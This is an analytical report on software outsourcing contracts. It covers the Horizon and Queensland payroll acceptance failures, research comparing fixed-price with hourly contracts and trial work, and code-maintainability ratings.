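In the shortcuts example, bundling makes the contractor bear the full 200,000 only if the fixed fee covers every later change, which IT buyers found difficult to specify. But the fee may not need to cover everything. The table assumes that the contractor fixes all faults without further payment, as in the earlier comparison of maintenance agreements, and charges its costs plus 20 percent for any change outside the fee.

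| Share of the extra change costs that the fee covers | Effect of the shortcuts on the contractor | Buyer's extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gain of 52,000 | 192,000 |
| A quarter | Gain of 4,000 | 144,000 |
| Half | Loss of 44,000 | 96,000 |
| All | Loss of 140,000 | 0 |

The contractor breaks even when the fee covers about 27 percent of the changes, so a ministry that could predict only a third of its changes, such as each year's new tax rates, would give the contractor enough reason to write sound code.

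This works only if the same program structure makes both the predicted and the unpredicted changes cheaper. The contractor might put the tax rates in one table, because it pays for changing them, and leave the rest of the program tangled, because it charges by the hour for everything else. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about measured and unmeasured work also applies here. The ministry could reduce the problem by defining the covered changes broadly. The fee might include any change to rates, pay bands, allowances or working patterns, up to an agreed number each year, so that the contractor couldn't predict which parts of the program it would have to edit at its own expense.

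POST describes a similar compromise, a hybrid contract with a fixed price for the part of the job that everyone understands and more flexible terms for the rest. The Inland Revenue, then the tax authority, went further. Its ten-year agreement with the IT company EDS, which began in 1994, had no fixed price because the department knew that tax policy would change. Many people regarded the arrangement as a model, and the National Audit Office found that it had helped the department to make significant changes on tight timetables. In April 2003, however, problems with the new tax credits system left hundreds of thousands of claimants waiting for their money.

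## Two systems accepted with known faults: Horizon in 1999 and Queensland Health payroll in 2010

ICL was already having difficulty with Horizon, the system it was building for the Post Office's branches, when it signed the Libra contract. Horizon later became notorious in Britain, as Queensland Health's payroll system did in Australia. In both cases the buyer knew the system had serious faults, but changed the conditions that would have kept it from going live and put it into use.

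### What ICL knew in 1998

In 1996 the Post Office and the Benefits Agency, which paid welfare benefits, awarded ICL a private finance contract for Horizon. The system had to record every sale at the counter and produce each branch's accounts, and the plan was for it to pay benefits by card as well. Subpostmasters, who run branches as their own businesses, would depend on it most.

Post Office Limited, which runs the network, said in its closing submissions to the public inquiry into Horizon that its staff kept asking ICL for design documents so they could check the work. ICL kept replying that the private finance contract didn't entitle them to any. Jeremy Folkes, one of the checkers, called this a "trust me, I'm a doctor" model. He and his colleagues also couldn't see ICL's fault records or how many bugs its testers were finding.

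By August 1998, faults in the counter software were coming in faster than ICL's programmers could clear them, so the company set up an internal task force to reduce the backlog. In about a month it closed 166 fault records, but some 211 new ones came in and 165 remained open. In its report, the task force blamed a lack of code reviews for "poor workmanship and bad code". Staff had also written design documents from the finished code. Such documents describe what a program does, mistakes included, so nobody can use them to check whether it does what it should. The task force feared "code decay", in which hurried repairs make a program steadily harder to repair.

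One of them, the development manager David McDonnell, wanted to rewrite the Cash Account, the part that produced the branches' accounts. He told the inquiry that his superiors didn't welcome the idea and sidelined him. In March 1999 an ICL paper ranked 13 possible improvements to the counter software by benefit, with better error messages first and rewriting the Cash Account last. McDonnell thought the order should have been reversed. ICL went on repairing the old code, and the words "hope for the best" appear at the end of a fault record from 2000.

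The Post Office says it first learned about the task force at the inquiry, and Folkes said the report would have tipped the balance towards abandoning Horizon. The Post Office has an interest in saying so, and its witnesses were remembering events more than twenty years old. But its claim that it couldn't see ICL's fault records held up fairly well. Several ICL witnesses had suggested in writing that it could, but backed away from this when questioned. One thought a Post Office employee had commented on a fault record about the Cash Account, but she turned out to work for ICL.

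The inquiry's own findings on these events belong in its second volume, which seems not to have been published by 13 October 2026. The update log of the Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026), a government page that tracks the inquiry's recommendations, has no entry for a new volume up to that date.

### Arguing about "high" and "medium"

In 1999 the government cancelled the benefit card, and on 28 July the Post Office signed a new agreement with ICL for the rest of the system. Under the original contract, Horizon would fail its acceptance test if it had even one unresolved high or medium fault. The new agreement still allowed no high faults, but it allowed up to twenty medium faults, with no more than ten against any one specification, if the two sides agreed a timetable for fixing them.

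If Horizon failed, ICL would get three months to correct it before a second test. If it failed again, the Post Office could end the contract. The supplier has since earned more than £2.5 billion from that contract, according to Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu finally thrown out of Post Office in £500m Horizon replacement deals*, so a lot of money depended on whether faults were graded "high" or "medium". Folkes thought ICL had a "massive incentive" to avoid high grades, and remembered the discussions as a "war of attrition".

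The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Acceptance Incident Forms re Receipts and Payments Mismatch* (1999) records some of that argument. Incident 298 was about counters that froze. ICL wanted to grade it low because freezes had fallen to their lowest level in twelve weeks, and said the fault would only be medium even if every branch had to restart its counters each week before doing its accounts. The Post Office considered it high because a freeze could put a counter out of use for about 40 minutes.

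Incident 218 was about training. Managers who had taken ICL's course still couldn't complete their branch accounts. ICL blamed the Post Office's management of the change and asked it to close the incident. By August the branches were doing better, but the Post Office refused to lower the incident's grade. It was planning to send its own staff to help every branch with its first accounts, so part of the improvement depended on the buyer's labour.

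The most serious incident was number 376, which Post Office staff noticed on 19 July. Some branch accounts didn't match the data that reached the Post Office's central systems. On 9 August a manager at ICL signed a form acknowledging that a subpostmaster might have to make good an error although "the error was produced by system failure rather than human failure". ICL graded the fault medium, and the grade was low in a second version of the form, dated two days later. ICL's commercial director later conceded to the inquiry that the fault had been a "show stopper" and that any grade below high was indefensible.

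On 16 August the Post Office still regarded all three incidents as high, and Horizon failed.

### Accepting Horizon on a promise

The two companies then held seven workshops to agree what would count as a solution. For incident 376, ICL proposed that installation could go ahead once the error rate had stayed at or below 1.5 percent for four weeks. The Post Office insisted on 0.6 percent over six weeks, and ICL also had to add an automatic check on the data by the end of the year.

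On 24 September 1999 the Post Office accepted Horizon, although ICL hadn't fully resolved any of the three incidents. ICL promised to use "reasonable endeavours" to do so. If it missed its targets, the Post Office could postpone installing Horizon in further branches from January. The Post Office suspended installation in late November, partly because of incident 376. By January, ICL was reporting an error rate of 0.06 percent, a tenth of the target rate, and installation resumed on 24 January.

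The conditional acceptance looks well run in that the Post Office kept some leverage and used it, and the measured errors fell. But the measurements were poorly suited to protecting subpostmasters. The automatic check compared the data recorded at the counter with that in the central systems. If the counter software recorded a sale wrongly and sent the wrong figure on, the two copies would agree and the check would miss the error.

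The contract also let the Post Office close incident 376 after four weeks in which the automatic check had caught every discrepancy. ICL therefore had to detect the errors but didn't have to eliminate them. The Post Office treated the condition as met on 20 March 2000, although cash imbalances continued that year.

If the 0.06 percent was the share of weekly branch accounts with a discrepancy, every 10,000 branches would produce about six wrong accounts a week, or roughly 300 a year. An accountant adding up the network's takings might reasonably ignore such a small rate, but a subpostmaster with one of the wrong accounts might have to pay the difference.

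### What the contract caused and what the Post Office did

British courts wrongly convicted nearly 1,000 people after Horizon showed money missing from their branches. Computer Weekly reports that a further 10,000 are eligible for compensation because the Post Office made them pay for losses that hadn't happened. Some victims went to prison, and some took their own lives. Compensation schemes have paid out about £1.5 billion, according to LBC's *Post Office names Fujitsu’s replacements to run scandal-hit Horizon system*. The Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* reports that a parliamentary committee has urged Fujitsu, which owned ICL, to make an interim payment "immediately".

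The contract helps explain how such software reached the branches. Its private finance terms kept the buyer's experts from seeing the code, and its rules for grading faults gave ICL a reason to understate their severity.

Bundling construction and operation didn't prevent this. As in Hart's model, ICL had no reason to care about harm to others, and an accounting error that nobody traced to the software probably cost ICL very little, because the subpostmaster paid for it.

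The Post Office chose to treat Horizon's figures as reliable evidence against the people using it, and the convictions went on until 2015. None of these terms made it prosecute anyone. It had reason to doubt the figures from the start. In its own evaluation of the training in August 1999, it predicted that accounting errors would "raise liability issues" with subpostmasters. ICL stated the same problem explicitly in its form on incident 376.

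If the Post Office had investigated each shortfall properly before demanding money, the same faults would mostly have led to extra work for staff and some written-off cash. Stricter acceptance tests would have reduced the number of faults, but they couldn't have caught faults introduced in later versions. So the Post Office's conduct is mostly to blame for the convictions, even though bad contract terms made false shortfalls more likely.

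The Post Office also concedes that its senior managers understood little about IT and should have listened to people such as Folkes. In February 2000 he wrote a paper on the limitations of ICL's work, and the inquiry had seen no evidence that anyone followed it up.

### Replacing Horizon in 2026

More than 25 years after accepting Horizon, the Post Office still depends on it and on Fujitsu. It tried to build a replacement itself but dropped the project over its cost, according to The Independent's *Post Office extends deal to use scandal-hit Horizon software*.

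The Post Office has now split the work in two. Accenture won a five-year contract worth £322.8 million to take over running Horizon. OneView Commerce, an American retail software company, won a contract worth £169.2 million over at least ten years to supply new software for the branches. The Post Office used to insist on software written for it alone, but OneView is supplying a standard product.

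The software contract was still unsigned on 17 June, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon software replacement contract* (2026). On 24 August OneView Commerce (2026) announced that it had signed, and gave the value as £141 million, which is the same sum without tax. OneView describes Accenture as already leading the move of Horizon's daily operations, so Accenture has presumably signed too, but OneView doesn't confirm this or give a date.

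The Post Office says Fujitsu will transfer knowledge, working methods and "key people" to Accenture. The Post Office's chief technology officer expects Fujitsu to be gone eight to twelve months after both signatures, and Horizon to be gone by 2030. If that period is counted from OneView's announcement, Fujitsu would leave between late April and late August 2027. Fujitsu's current contract extension ends on 31 March 2027, so the Post Office may need another one.

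### Queensland's payroll before launch

Queensland Health needed a new payroll system because its old one, LATTICE, was going out of support. *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry* (Chesterman, 2013) describes the replacement in detail. The state appointed Chesterman, a retired judge, to investigate it.

In December 2007 Queensland hired IBM to build shared systems for many departments, beginning with the health payroll, which was due by the end of July 2008. By October 2008 IBM had met none of its targets. It had received about A$32 million of the A$98 million price and was forecasting a total cost of A$181 million. The state cut the contract to the health payroll alone.

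The parties had allowed about a month to write down what the payroll system had to do. The head of information at another health service told the inquiry that the same exercise had taken his organisation three years. State officials assumed that IBM had to deliver whatever was needed to pay people correctly, but IBM considered itself bound only by the written scope. Chesterman found that a payroll system built to that scope would have failed entirely.

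When a test produced the wrong pay, the two sides therefore argued about whether IBM had made an error or the state had forgotten to mention a rule. In June 2009 a senior official authorised an amendment that paid IBM millions more, believing it would guarantee a working system. She later accepted that the amendment contained no such requirement.

The state's testers ignored the written scope and ran realistic pay cases to see whether people got the right money. They recorded 2,422 defects over four rounds, including 14 "showstoppers" and 805 major defects in the last round. IBM objected that the totals were misleading, and both sides' witnesses agreed that a fifth to a quarter of some of the reports were duplicates or false alarms, though that still leaves a large number. Chesterman also pointed out that tracing a wrong payment to a missing requirement is no comfort to a buyer, since somebody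 still gets the wrong pay.

### How the state changed the grades and the rules

Under the original rule, the payroll system couldn't enter or leave user testing with any severity 1 or 2 defects. In May 2009 the project board decided to disregard the severity grades and ask only whether each problem had to be solved before launch. In July officials downgraded a number of severity 2 defects to severity 3 so that the next round of testing could begin, and the briefing that recommended this gave no proper reason. The board then let the system enter the final round with 11 severity 2 defects outstanding.

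The most important change came on 24 December 2009, when an amendment called Change 208 allowed severity 2 defects to remain as long as there was a "comprehensive management plan" for them. Under the amendment, the system counted as having passed. The table compares this with what happened to Horizon.

| System | Earlier condition | Later condition |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon, July 1999 | No unresolved high or medium faults | No high faults and at most 20 medium ones, with a timetable |
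| Horizon, September 1999 | No high faults | Three disputed high faults, with targets and a promise of reasonable endeavours |
| Queensland payroll, December 2009 | No severity 1 or 2 defects | No severity 1 defects, and a management plan for the others |

David Manfield, an independent expert, told the inquiry that regrading a defect can be acceptable if the reasons are on record and users have a workaround. But he found the scale of the regrading here a cause for "great concern". Workarounds also take staff time, and a plan with dozens of them may need more clerks than the buyer has. In January 2010, one of the state's managers worried that staff were adding defects to the plan before anybody had worked out how to handle them.

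That month the test manager, Brett Cowan, told the state it could either delay the launch for a full system test or go ahead and accept many problems whose number and severity nobody could estimate. Manfield said he had never seen "such an unequivocal sign of distress in a project".

The board launched anyway, on 14 March 2010. Its members feared LATTICE would collapse and leave 78,000 people unpaid. Delay would also cost about A$1 million a month, and the staff were exhausted. Chesterman accepted that LATTICE was a worry, but blamed the board for not seriously looking for ways to keep it going. One manager thought LATTICE could have lasted another six months, though she expected a proper restart to take two years.

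The state also did not do a full parallel run, in which the old and new systems both calculate everyone's pay and staff compare the results. A parallel run could have revealed errors before anyone was paid the wrong amount.

### What the settlement gave up

The state still hadn't given final acceptance. Under the amended contract, IBM had to complete three pay runs with no severity 1 or 2 defects by 30 April 2010. The state found none of the first three acceptable and withheld the remaining payments. Its lawyers thought its position was strong and IBM's was weak. They warned that IBM would probably want the state to give up all its claims in any settlement.

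In September 2010 the state settled on roughly those terms. The system then had about 94 significant defects. IBM agreed to correct 35 priority items and to support the payroll at no extra charge until the end of October. In return, the state gave up its claims for late delivery and for defects, including those not yet found. It also lost the rest of the warranty, so from November it was responsible for any new faults.

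Settling was attractive mainly because IBM would keep helping while the payroll was unstable. But the contract already entitled the state to up to six months of help after termination. IBM was supposed to have drafted an exit plan within six months of the start, but none existed. A passage in Chesterman's report is headed "No Risk of Catastrophic Collapse if IBM's Services were to be Terminated", so he evidently thought the state had overestimated the danger.

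But suing wouldn't have recovered most of the money. The contract capped IBM's liability at the contract's value, initially A$88 million, though later amendments may have raised it. Chesterman's report estimates that the payroll would cost about A$1.2 billion over eight years. *Health Payroll Commission of Inquiry announced*, a Queensland Government statement that blamed the government's political opponents, put the figure at A$1.25 billion or more. A$88 million would have covered about 7 percent of the lower figure.

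Any payroll for 78,000 people costs money to run, so much of the A$1.2 billion isn't damage. But this one needed about 1,000 employees to process the data for each fortnight's pay. Delaying the launch for six months would have cost the state A$6 million, about as much as two weeks of the new payroll at A$150 million a year. A delay would have been worthwhile even if it had cut only a small part of the later cost.

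### Ordinary contracts

People know about Horizon and the Queensland payroll because they went so badly. Many buyers accept software with a list of known faults, the supplier fixes them, and nobody holds an inquiry. Two scandals could occur even if nearly all such acceptances turned out well. These cases therefore can't show how risky the practice is, or how often suppliers and buyers lower fault grades to meet a deadline.

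They also can't show what a stricter buyer would have achieved. LATTICE might have failed during a delay, and the Post Office might have ended up with an unfinished system and a lawsuit. Investigators also read old warnings knowing what happened next, so Cowan's report looks even clearer to them than it did to the tired people who received it.

Both buyers were also large public bodies replacing systems they couldn't do without. A firm that spends 500,000 on a stock system can often keep using its spreadsheets for another three months, so it can more easily refuse a bad delivery.

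The cases do show that a strict acceptance threshold protects a buyer only while the buyer is willing to enforce it, because the two parties can always agree to change it. To find out how often they do, and what it costs, researchers would need a sample of contracts chosen without regard to how they turned out.

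## Fixed price, hourly pay and trial work: studies of outsourced projects since 2000

Horizon and the Queensland payroll drew attention because they failed, but since 2000 researchers have also collected records of hundreds of ordinary software projects, most of them from Indian outsourcing firms or websites where clients hire freelancers. The researchers mainly asked whether contractors do better work for a fixed price or for hourly pay, and how a buyer can recognise a good contractor before signing.

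### Who pays when the work takes longer

Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor pays for any overrun and keeps any saving. Under a time-and-materials contract, the buyer pays for the hours worked, including any overrun. Fink and Lichtenstein (2014) set out the standard economic reasoning in *Why Project Size Matters for Contract Choice in Software Development Outsourcing*. A fixed price gives the contractor a strong reason to keep costs down, but it puts the risk on the contractor, which can usually bear it less well than the buyer. It may also lead the contractor to save money on quality that the buyer can't easily measure.

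Hourly pay removes that temptation. Suppose the contractor in the shortcuts example charges its costs plus 20 percent. If it skips 60,000 of careful work, it loses the 12,000 profit it would have billed on that work. If it does the work, the buyer pays 72,000 more but avoids 200,000 in later costs, a gain of 128,000. The buyer would lose that gain if the contractor also billed 128,000 for unnecessary work.

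The bill under an hourly contract can grow. *The Power of Renegotiation and Monitoring in Software Outsourcing* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes an hourly contract between British Columbia's health ministry and IBM. The ministry expected to pay US$16.2 million, but the price rose to US$73.5 million after renegotiation, though for much more work.

Hourly pay could also make the code worse. *Transaction Cost Economics and Industry Maturity in IT Outsourcing* (Dongus, Yetton and colleagues, 2014) cites two studies in which contractors assigned more of their trained staff to fixed-price projects, where overruns cost them money. A buyer who pays by the hour may therefore get a team that has no reason to take shortcuts but is less skilled at writing sound code. It's unclear from theory alone which of these differences affects the code more.

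### Harder projects get different contracts

Comparing the average results of the two contract types can be misleading, because buyers and contractors don't choose them at random. Suppose an easy project has 10 faults under a fixed price and a hard one has 20, and hourly pay would cut both numbers by a tenth. If a fifth of the fixed-price projects and four fifths of the hourly projects are hard, the fixed-price projects average 12 faults and the hourly projects 16.2. Hourly pay then appears to produce 35 percent more faults, although it reduces the number in every project.

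Real contracts show this kind of sorting. *Contracts in Offshore Software Development* (Gopal and colleagues, 2003) examined 93 projects by one Indian contractor and found that uncertain requirements, team size and staff shortages helped to explain which contract the parties chose. Fink and Lichtenstein studied contracts signed by a large European bank and found that larger projects had less detailed specifications for their size, which made hourly pay more likely.

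The way projects are sorted into contract types may have changed over time. Dongus and colleagues combined 29 studies covering 6,343 projects and found that uncertainty helped to explain the choice of contract in the outsourcing industry's early years, but not after the industry matured. That would remove one source of bias from newer data, but others remain, such as the parties' bargaining power and their past dealings.

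Researchers can try to correct for the sorting by estimating how likely each project was to get each type of contract. The correction is only as good as that estimate. Assigning contracts at random would be safer, but few companies would allow it.

### Reputation and repeat business

*Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting* (Banerjee and Duflo, 2000) covers 230 custom software projects by 125 Indian firms. According to Fink and Lichtenstein, 58 percent of the contracts had a fixed price, 15 percent paid by the hour and 27 percent combined the two.

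*Firms and Contracts Lecture 1* (Olken 2008) explains the reasoning behind the study. Nobody knows how difficult a custom program is until work starts, and if it runs late, each side can blame the other. The buyer can protect itself with a fixed price or by threatening not to hire the software firm again. But a fixed price leaves the firm with all the risk and gives the buyer a reason to misbehave, for instance by demanding more than it ordered. The firm will therefore prefer hourly pay, but the buyer will agree to it only if the firm has a good reputation.

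Banerjee and Duflo found that both the original contracts and the outcomes after renegotiation varied with signs of a firm's reputation, such as its age and whether it had worked for the client before. Firms with weaker reputations were more likely to get fixed-price contracts.

These studies measured the type of contract, the size of any overrun and who paid for it. The results are evidence that buyers give better terms to firms they trust, but they don't show that those firms write code that is easier to change. They also make the sorting problem worse, because if hourly projects turned out to have better code, the reason might be that reputable firms do more of them.

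Olken also presents a model by the economist Jean Tirole of when the prospect of more work keeps a supplier honest. The buyer can see whether the work is good but can't prove it in court. After one bad delivery, it never again pays that supplier for good work. If the price is *p*, good work costs *G*, bad work costs nothing and the relationship has a chance λ of ending in each period, the supplier does good work when:

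(p − G) / λ ≥ p

The left side is the supplier's expected profit from doing good work for as long as the relationship lasts, and the right side is what it earns by cheating once. Since the buyer won't pay more than *H*, the value of good work, the condition can hold only if λ ≤ 1 − G/H.

The same reasoning applies to the shortcuts example. Suppose the contractor earns 50,000 on a careful project and 110,000 on one with shortcuts. If the buyer discovers the shortcuts before awarding the next project, careful work pays as long as the contractor expects at least a 55 percent chance of getting another project each time. If the buyer finds out only after a second project, that chance must be at least 74 percent. Poor structure often goes unnoticed for a year or more, so the promise of repeat business protects buyers less against tangled code than against a program that crashes in its first week.

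### Quality under the two contracts

In *The role of contracts on quality and returns to quality*, Gopal and Koka (2010) compared 100 projects by a leading Indian contractor and found higher quality under fixed prices. They argued that the contractor put better-trained people on those projects because it had more to lose. Higher quality also went with higher profit margins, but only under fixed prices.

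In *The Asymmetric Benefits of Relational Governance*, the same two researchers, Gopal and Koka, then studied when a flexible relationship between the parties helps. They used 105 projects, 61 at a fixed price and 44 on hourly pay, by a Bangalore firm with about 5,000 employees. One of the firm's managers rated how flexible the parties had been about payment, warranties, testing, disputes and project management. The ratings measure how the parties behaved, although the researchers think such flexibility depends on trust.

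More flexible relationships between client and contractor were associated with higher quality under hourly pay. They made almost no difference to quality under fixed prices, but were associated with higher profits for the contractor. Gopal and Koka conclude that flexibility helps whichever side the contract exposes to more risk. For example, a contractor paid by the hour and on good terms with its client might assign better programmers than the contract requires.

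The quality ratings also came from the contractor, because the researchers thought clients would find quality hard to judge. They had defect records for only 46 projects. In those, the ratings were lower when acceptance testing found more defects or there were more requests for modifications, so they weren't arbitrary. But the same manager rated flexibility and quality, and may have rated both highly for a client they liked. That would not easily explain why the link between the two appeared only under hourly pay. The results were broadly similar after statistical correction for the choice of contract.

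Fink and Lichtenstein describe the samples in the two papers as subsets of a single dataset, so the second paper doesn't independently support the finding that fixed prices go with higher quality. Some support comes from Huang and Wang's *Contract Choice, Moral Hazard, and Performance Evaluation* (2023), a study of data analysis projects on the freelancing website Upwork. Clients gave significantly lower ratings to freelancers on hourly pay, though the gap was smaller for work that needed more skill. A client's rating can reflect annoyance at the bill as well as the quality of the work, and a client who has just received a program can't yet know how hard it will be to change.

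### Support after delivery and hybrid contracts

Dey, Fan and Zhang (2010), in *Design and Analysis of Contracts for Software Outsourcing*, included support after delivery in a mathematical model, along with quality, delivery time, costs and payment. Fixed prices are relatively inefficient but often suit simple, short projects. Hourly pay suits more complex projects if the buyer can audit the work cheaply and well. A contract that ties payment to the quality of the system can give the two sides the best possible combined result. To tie payment to how tangled the code is, the parties would first have to agree how to measure that.

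Huang and colleagues' later model covers development, testing and maintenance. After development, the buyer and contractor can renegotiate how long to test. Longer testing finds more bugs but delays the release. A contractor that expects a share of the gain from this renegotiation may work harder beforehand, and is more likely to if the system will be used for longer. The best contract depends on bargaining power. A fixed price and the prospect of renegotiation may be enough when the contractor's position is strong. When it is weaker, the buyer can add hourly pay and checks on the work if those checks are cheap. The model treats quality as freedom from bugs, so it doesn't apply directly to a program that runs correctly but is hard to change.

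Many contracts combine the two kinds of payment, like the hybrids that POST described. Paying a fixed price for development and then an hourly rate for maintenance can be costly. According to Fink and Lichtenstein's summary of a 2004 study of 17 fixed-price projects, Lichtenstein judged fixed prices alone inefficient, particularly because the contractors did major maintenance work on hourly pay. In the earlier comparison of maintenance agreements, the contractor gained 76,000 from its shortcuts under this combination, more than under any other arrangement.

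When a project combines fixed-price and hourly work, the contractor can gain by billing fixed-price work by the hour. A programmer who spends the morning on the fixed-price part of a payroll system and the afternoon on the hourly part might record the whole day as hourly. The buyer would then need to check the timesheets, which a fixed price was supposed to make unnecessary.

A target-cost contract avoids the split. In a common form, the parties agree an expected cost and share any saving or overrun. If they share equally, the contractor in the example keeps only 30,000 of the 60,000 it saves by taking shortcuts. Repairs under a three-year fault warranty would cost it 30,000 and cancel that gain, whereas under a fixed price the warranty had to last nine years. This works only if the contractor can't charge warranty repairs to the shared costs. The buyer also has to accept part of any overrun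 and needs access to the contractor's accounts.

### Six contractors, one specification

Contract terms may matter less than who does the work. In 2012 Magne Jørgensen, a researcher at Simula, asked for bids on a small database system through vWorker, a website for hiring software developers. He received 16 proposals, priced from $99 to $15,660, as he reports in *Better Selection of Software Providers Through Trialsourcing*. He hired six bidders to build the same system, each at its own fixed price. All six had suitable experience and average ratings above 9.6 out of 10 from earlier clients.

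Jørgensen gave the contractors the same 11-page specification and accepted a system only after it had passed every test. The contractors therefore corrected the errors in the table before acceptance.

| Contractor | Price (US$) | Hours worked | Errors in testing (major ones) | Hours estimated for an extension | Readability of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 412 | 29 | 20 (4) | 2 | Good |
| B | 799 | 84 | 36 (13) | 12 | Medium |
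| C | 1,250 | 187 | 25 (7) | 22 | Medium |
| D | 2,177 | 242 | 30 (7) | 17 | Medium |
| E | 5,177 | 527 | 40 (16) | 54 | Very poor |
| F | 5,684 | 474 | 27 (5) | 40 | Poor |

The two most expensive contractors wrote the least readable code, and they expected a later extension to take at least twenty times as long as A did. Jørgensen admits that a cautious client would probably have avoided A because its bid was so low. Hourly rates would also have been a poor guide, because A earned about $14 for each hour it actually worked, more than any of the others, yet its system was the cheapest.

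An outside programmer judged the code's readability, but the contractors themselves estimated how much work the extension would take. Their estimates for the original system had been unreliable: contractor E estimated 180 hours and took 527. Nobody built the extension, so the actual work required is unknown. Six contractors are too few to show that cheap bidders usually write better code, but the study does show that contractors with similar ratings and CVs can produce very different work.

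### Trying contractors out

Jørgensen proposes trial work, in which the buyer pays several candidates for a small piece of work before awarding the main contract. A telecoms company did this on a large scale by giving two similar projects to two bidders, each with a team of about 20. The bidders looked equally good on paper. One delivered on time and with good quality. The other delivered about 70 percent of the required functions by the deadline, and the company estimated its cost at about 150 percent of the better team's.

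A previous project can also serve as a trial. Jørgensen analysed 8,571 fixed-price vWorker projects worth more than $1,000, each with at least two bidders. He counted a project as a failure if it was cancelled or the client rated the result 3 or less out of 10, and 38 percent failed. After he adjusted for price, experience and past ratings, projects had less than half the risk of failure when the client had hired the contractor before. Clients may know things about a contractor that public ratings don't show. But they also rehire contractors to work on programs those contractors already know, and this follow-up work is easier whoever does it.

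vWorker also let clients pay several contractors to build the first part of a system and then choose one to finish it. None of the first 176 projects to use this option failed, while 14 percent of the others did. At that rate, about 25 of the 176 would have failed, so chance can't explain the difference. Careful clients could explain some of it, since anyone who organises a paid trial probably also writes a clearer specification. Trials attracted about two bidders instead of the usual ten, perhaps because weaker contractors stayed away or because good ones disliked competing like this.

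### The 2021 experiment

Jørgensen and Grov tested both trial work and type of payment in *A field experiment on trialsourcing and the effect of contract types* (2021). They invited 57 freelancers with relevant experience and good ratings to do a two-hour task, and 36 completed it acceptably. The researchers then asked some of these, assigned at random, for a fixed-price proposal and others for an hourly one. They accepted eight proposals of each kind and compared the 16 projects.

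Jørgensen and Grov think the task may have kept out people without the necessary skills. Among the freelancers they hired, however, performance on the task largely didn't predict performance on the project. Once a test has removed the weakest candidates, the rest are more alike, so their scores predict less. A two-hour task also can't test very well whether candidates ask questions when a specification is incomplete. Jørgensen had earlier recommended trials of at least one or two weeks with an incomplete specification, so that candidates would have to ask.

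Hourly pay seems to have led to lower costs than fixed prices, but not to a better process or product. One possible reason for the lower costs is that fixed-price bidders add an allowance for overruns, which the client pays even if none happen.

This design is stronger than Gopal and Koka's for testing whether the type of contract changes quality, because the researchers chose at random who would make which kind of offer. But with eight projects in each group, it could detect only a very large difference. The researchers also accepted fewer than half of the possible proposals, which could have made the two groups less alike.

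Both results could also be right. Gopal and Koka attributed the better quality of fixed-price work to large firms putting their best people on it, which a freelancer working alone can't do. A ministry that pays a large firm by the hour should therefore ask for named programmers, because it has little reason to expect sounder code from hourly pay alone.

None of these studies appears to have followed the software through years of use. Jørgensen's extension estimates come closest to measuring deferred cost, and a buyer could improve on them by running its own trial. The ministry could pay three candidates 10,000 each to build a small part of the payroll, then have each make the same change to another candidate's code. Slow changes would suggest that the code is hard for outsiders to understand, though the buyer would have to allow for differences in skill between the people making them. The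 trial would cost 30,000, so it would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of the 200,000 in deferred costs by 15 percentage points, or by less if the ministry could use some of the trial code.

Jørgensen warns that a contractor may use its best developers for the trial and more average ones afterwards. Even the same developers may take more care while competing for the contract than when behind schedule a year later. The ministry could name the trial programmers in the main contract and repeat the exchange of code partway through the project, while it still has payments to withhold.

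## Maintainability ratings and code-quality clauses since 2007

Having candidates change each other's code takes a lot of programmers' time. Measuring the structure of source code by computer takes much less. If those measurements predict how expensive later changes will be, a ministry can write a minimum score into its payroll contract and check that the code meets it before signing off.

### From a definition to a measurement

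The international standard ISO/IEC 25010, which replaced ISO 9126 in 2011, treats maintainability as one of several characteristics of software quality. It divides maintainability into five parts: modularity (how separate the pieces of a program are), reusability (whether those pieces can be used elsewhere), analysability (how easily people can find what to change), modifiability (how easily they can change it without causing faults), and testability (how easily they can test the result).

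These definitions don't tell a buyer how to score source code. *A Practical Model for Measuring Maintainability* (Heitlager, Kuipers and Visser, 2007) pointed out that the measures published with ISO 9126 mostly timed maintenance staff at work. A buyer can collect such figures only after accepting the software.

The three worked for the Software Improvement Group (SIG), a Dutch consultancy. For four years they had used an older score called the Maintainability Index:

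171 − 5.2 ln(V) − 0.23 C − 16.2 ln(L) + 50 sin √(2.46 M)

V depends on the number of symbols in the code, C is the average complexity of its parts, L is their average length and M is the percentage of comment lines. Researchers had chosen the formula because it matched the opinions of engineers who maintained a set of programs. SIG's clients couldn't tell from a low score what to repair, and the averages hid the few very complicated parts where problems seemed to start. The formula also includes the sine of a square root, so a contractor that lost a payment over a low score would have good reason to complain.

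### The five properties

Heitlager and colleagues' replacement grades five properties of the code from ++ down to −−. Several concern units, the smallest pieces of a program that people can run and test separately.

Volume is the amount of code. Complexity is roughly the number of separate paths through a unit, so a unit with no branches has a complexity of 1 and each "if" adds one. The model rates a complexity of 11 to 20 as a moderate risk, 21 to 50 as high and anything above 50 as very high. It then calculates the share of the program's lines in each band. Duplication is the share of lines that belong to a block of six or more lines repeated exactly elsewhere. The other two properties are unit length and the share of the code that the programmers' automated tests run.

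| Grade | Lines of Java | Most code allowed at moderate, high and very high risk | Duplicated code | Code that tests run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ++ | Up to 66,000 | 25%, 0%, 0% | Up to 3% | 95% or more |
| + | Up to 246,000 | 30%, 5%, 0% | Up to 5% | 80% or more |
| o | Up to 665,000 | 40%, 10%, 0% | Up to 10% | 60% or more |
| − | Up to 1.31 million | 50%, 15%, 5% | Up to 20% | 20% or more |
| −− | More | More | More | Less |

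Unit length has similar bands with its own limits. SIG set the complexity limits from experience and kept them because they sorted systems much as experts did.

### A rating worked by hand

Suppose the ministry's payroll system has 50,000 lines of Java, which is rated ++ for volume. Very complex units contain 3,000 of those lines, or 6 percent, so complexity is rated −−. Duplicated blocks make up 6,000 lines, or 12 percent, so duplication is rated −. Many units are too long, so unit size is also rated −. The tests run 65 percent of the code, so test coverage is rated o.

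The 2007 model used the older standard's four parts of maintainability and graded each part by averaging the grades of the properties that affect it most. In the average, ++ counts as 2, o as 0 and −− as −2.

| Part of maintainability | Grades averaged | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Analysability | Volume 2, duplication −1, unit size −1, testing 0 | 0 |
| Changeability | Complexity −2, duplication −1 | −1.5 |
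| Stability | Testing 0 | 0 |
| Testability | Complexity −2, unit size −1, testing 0 | −1 |

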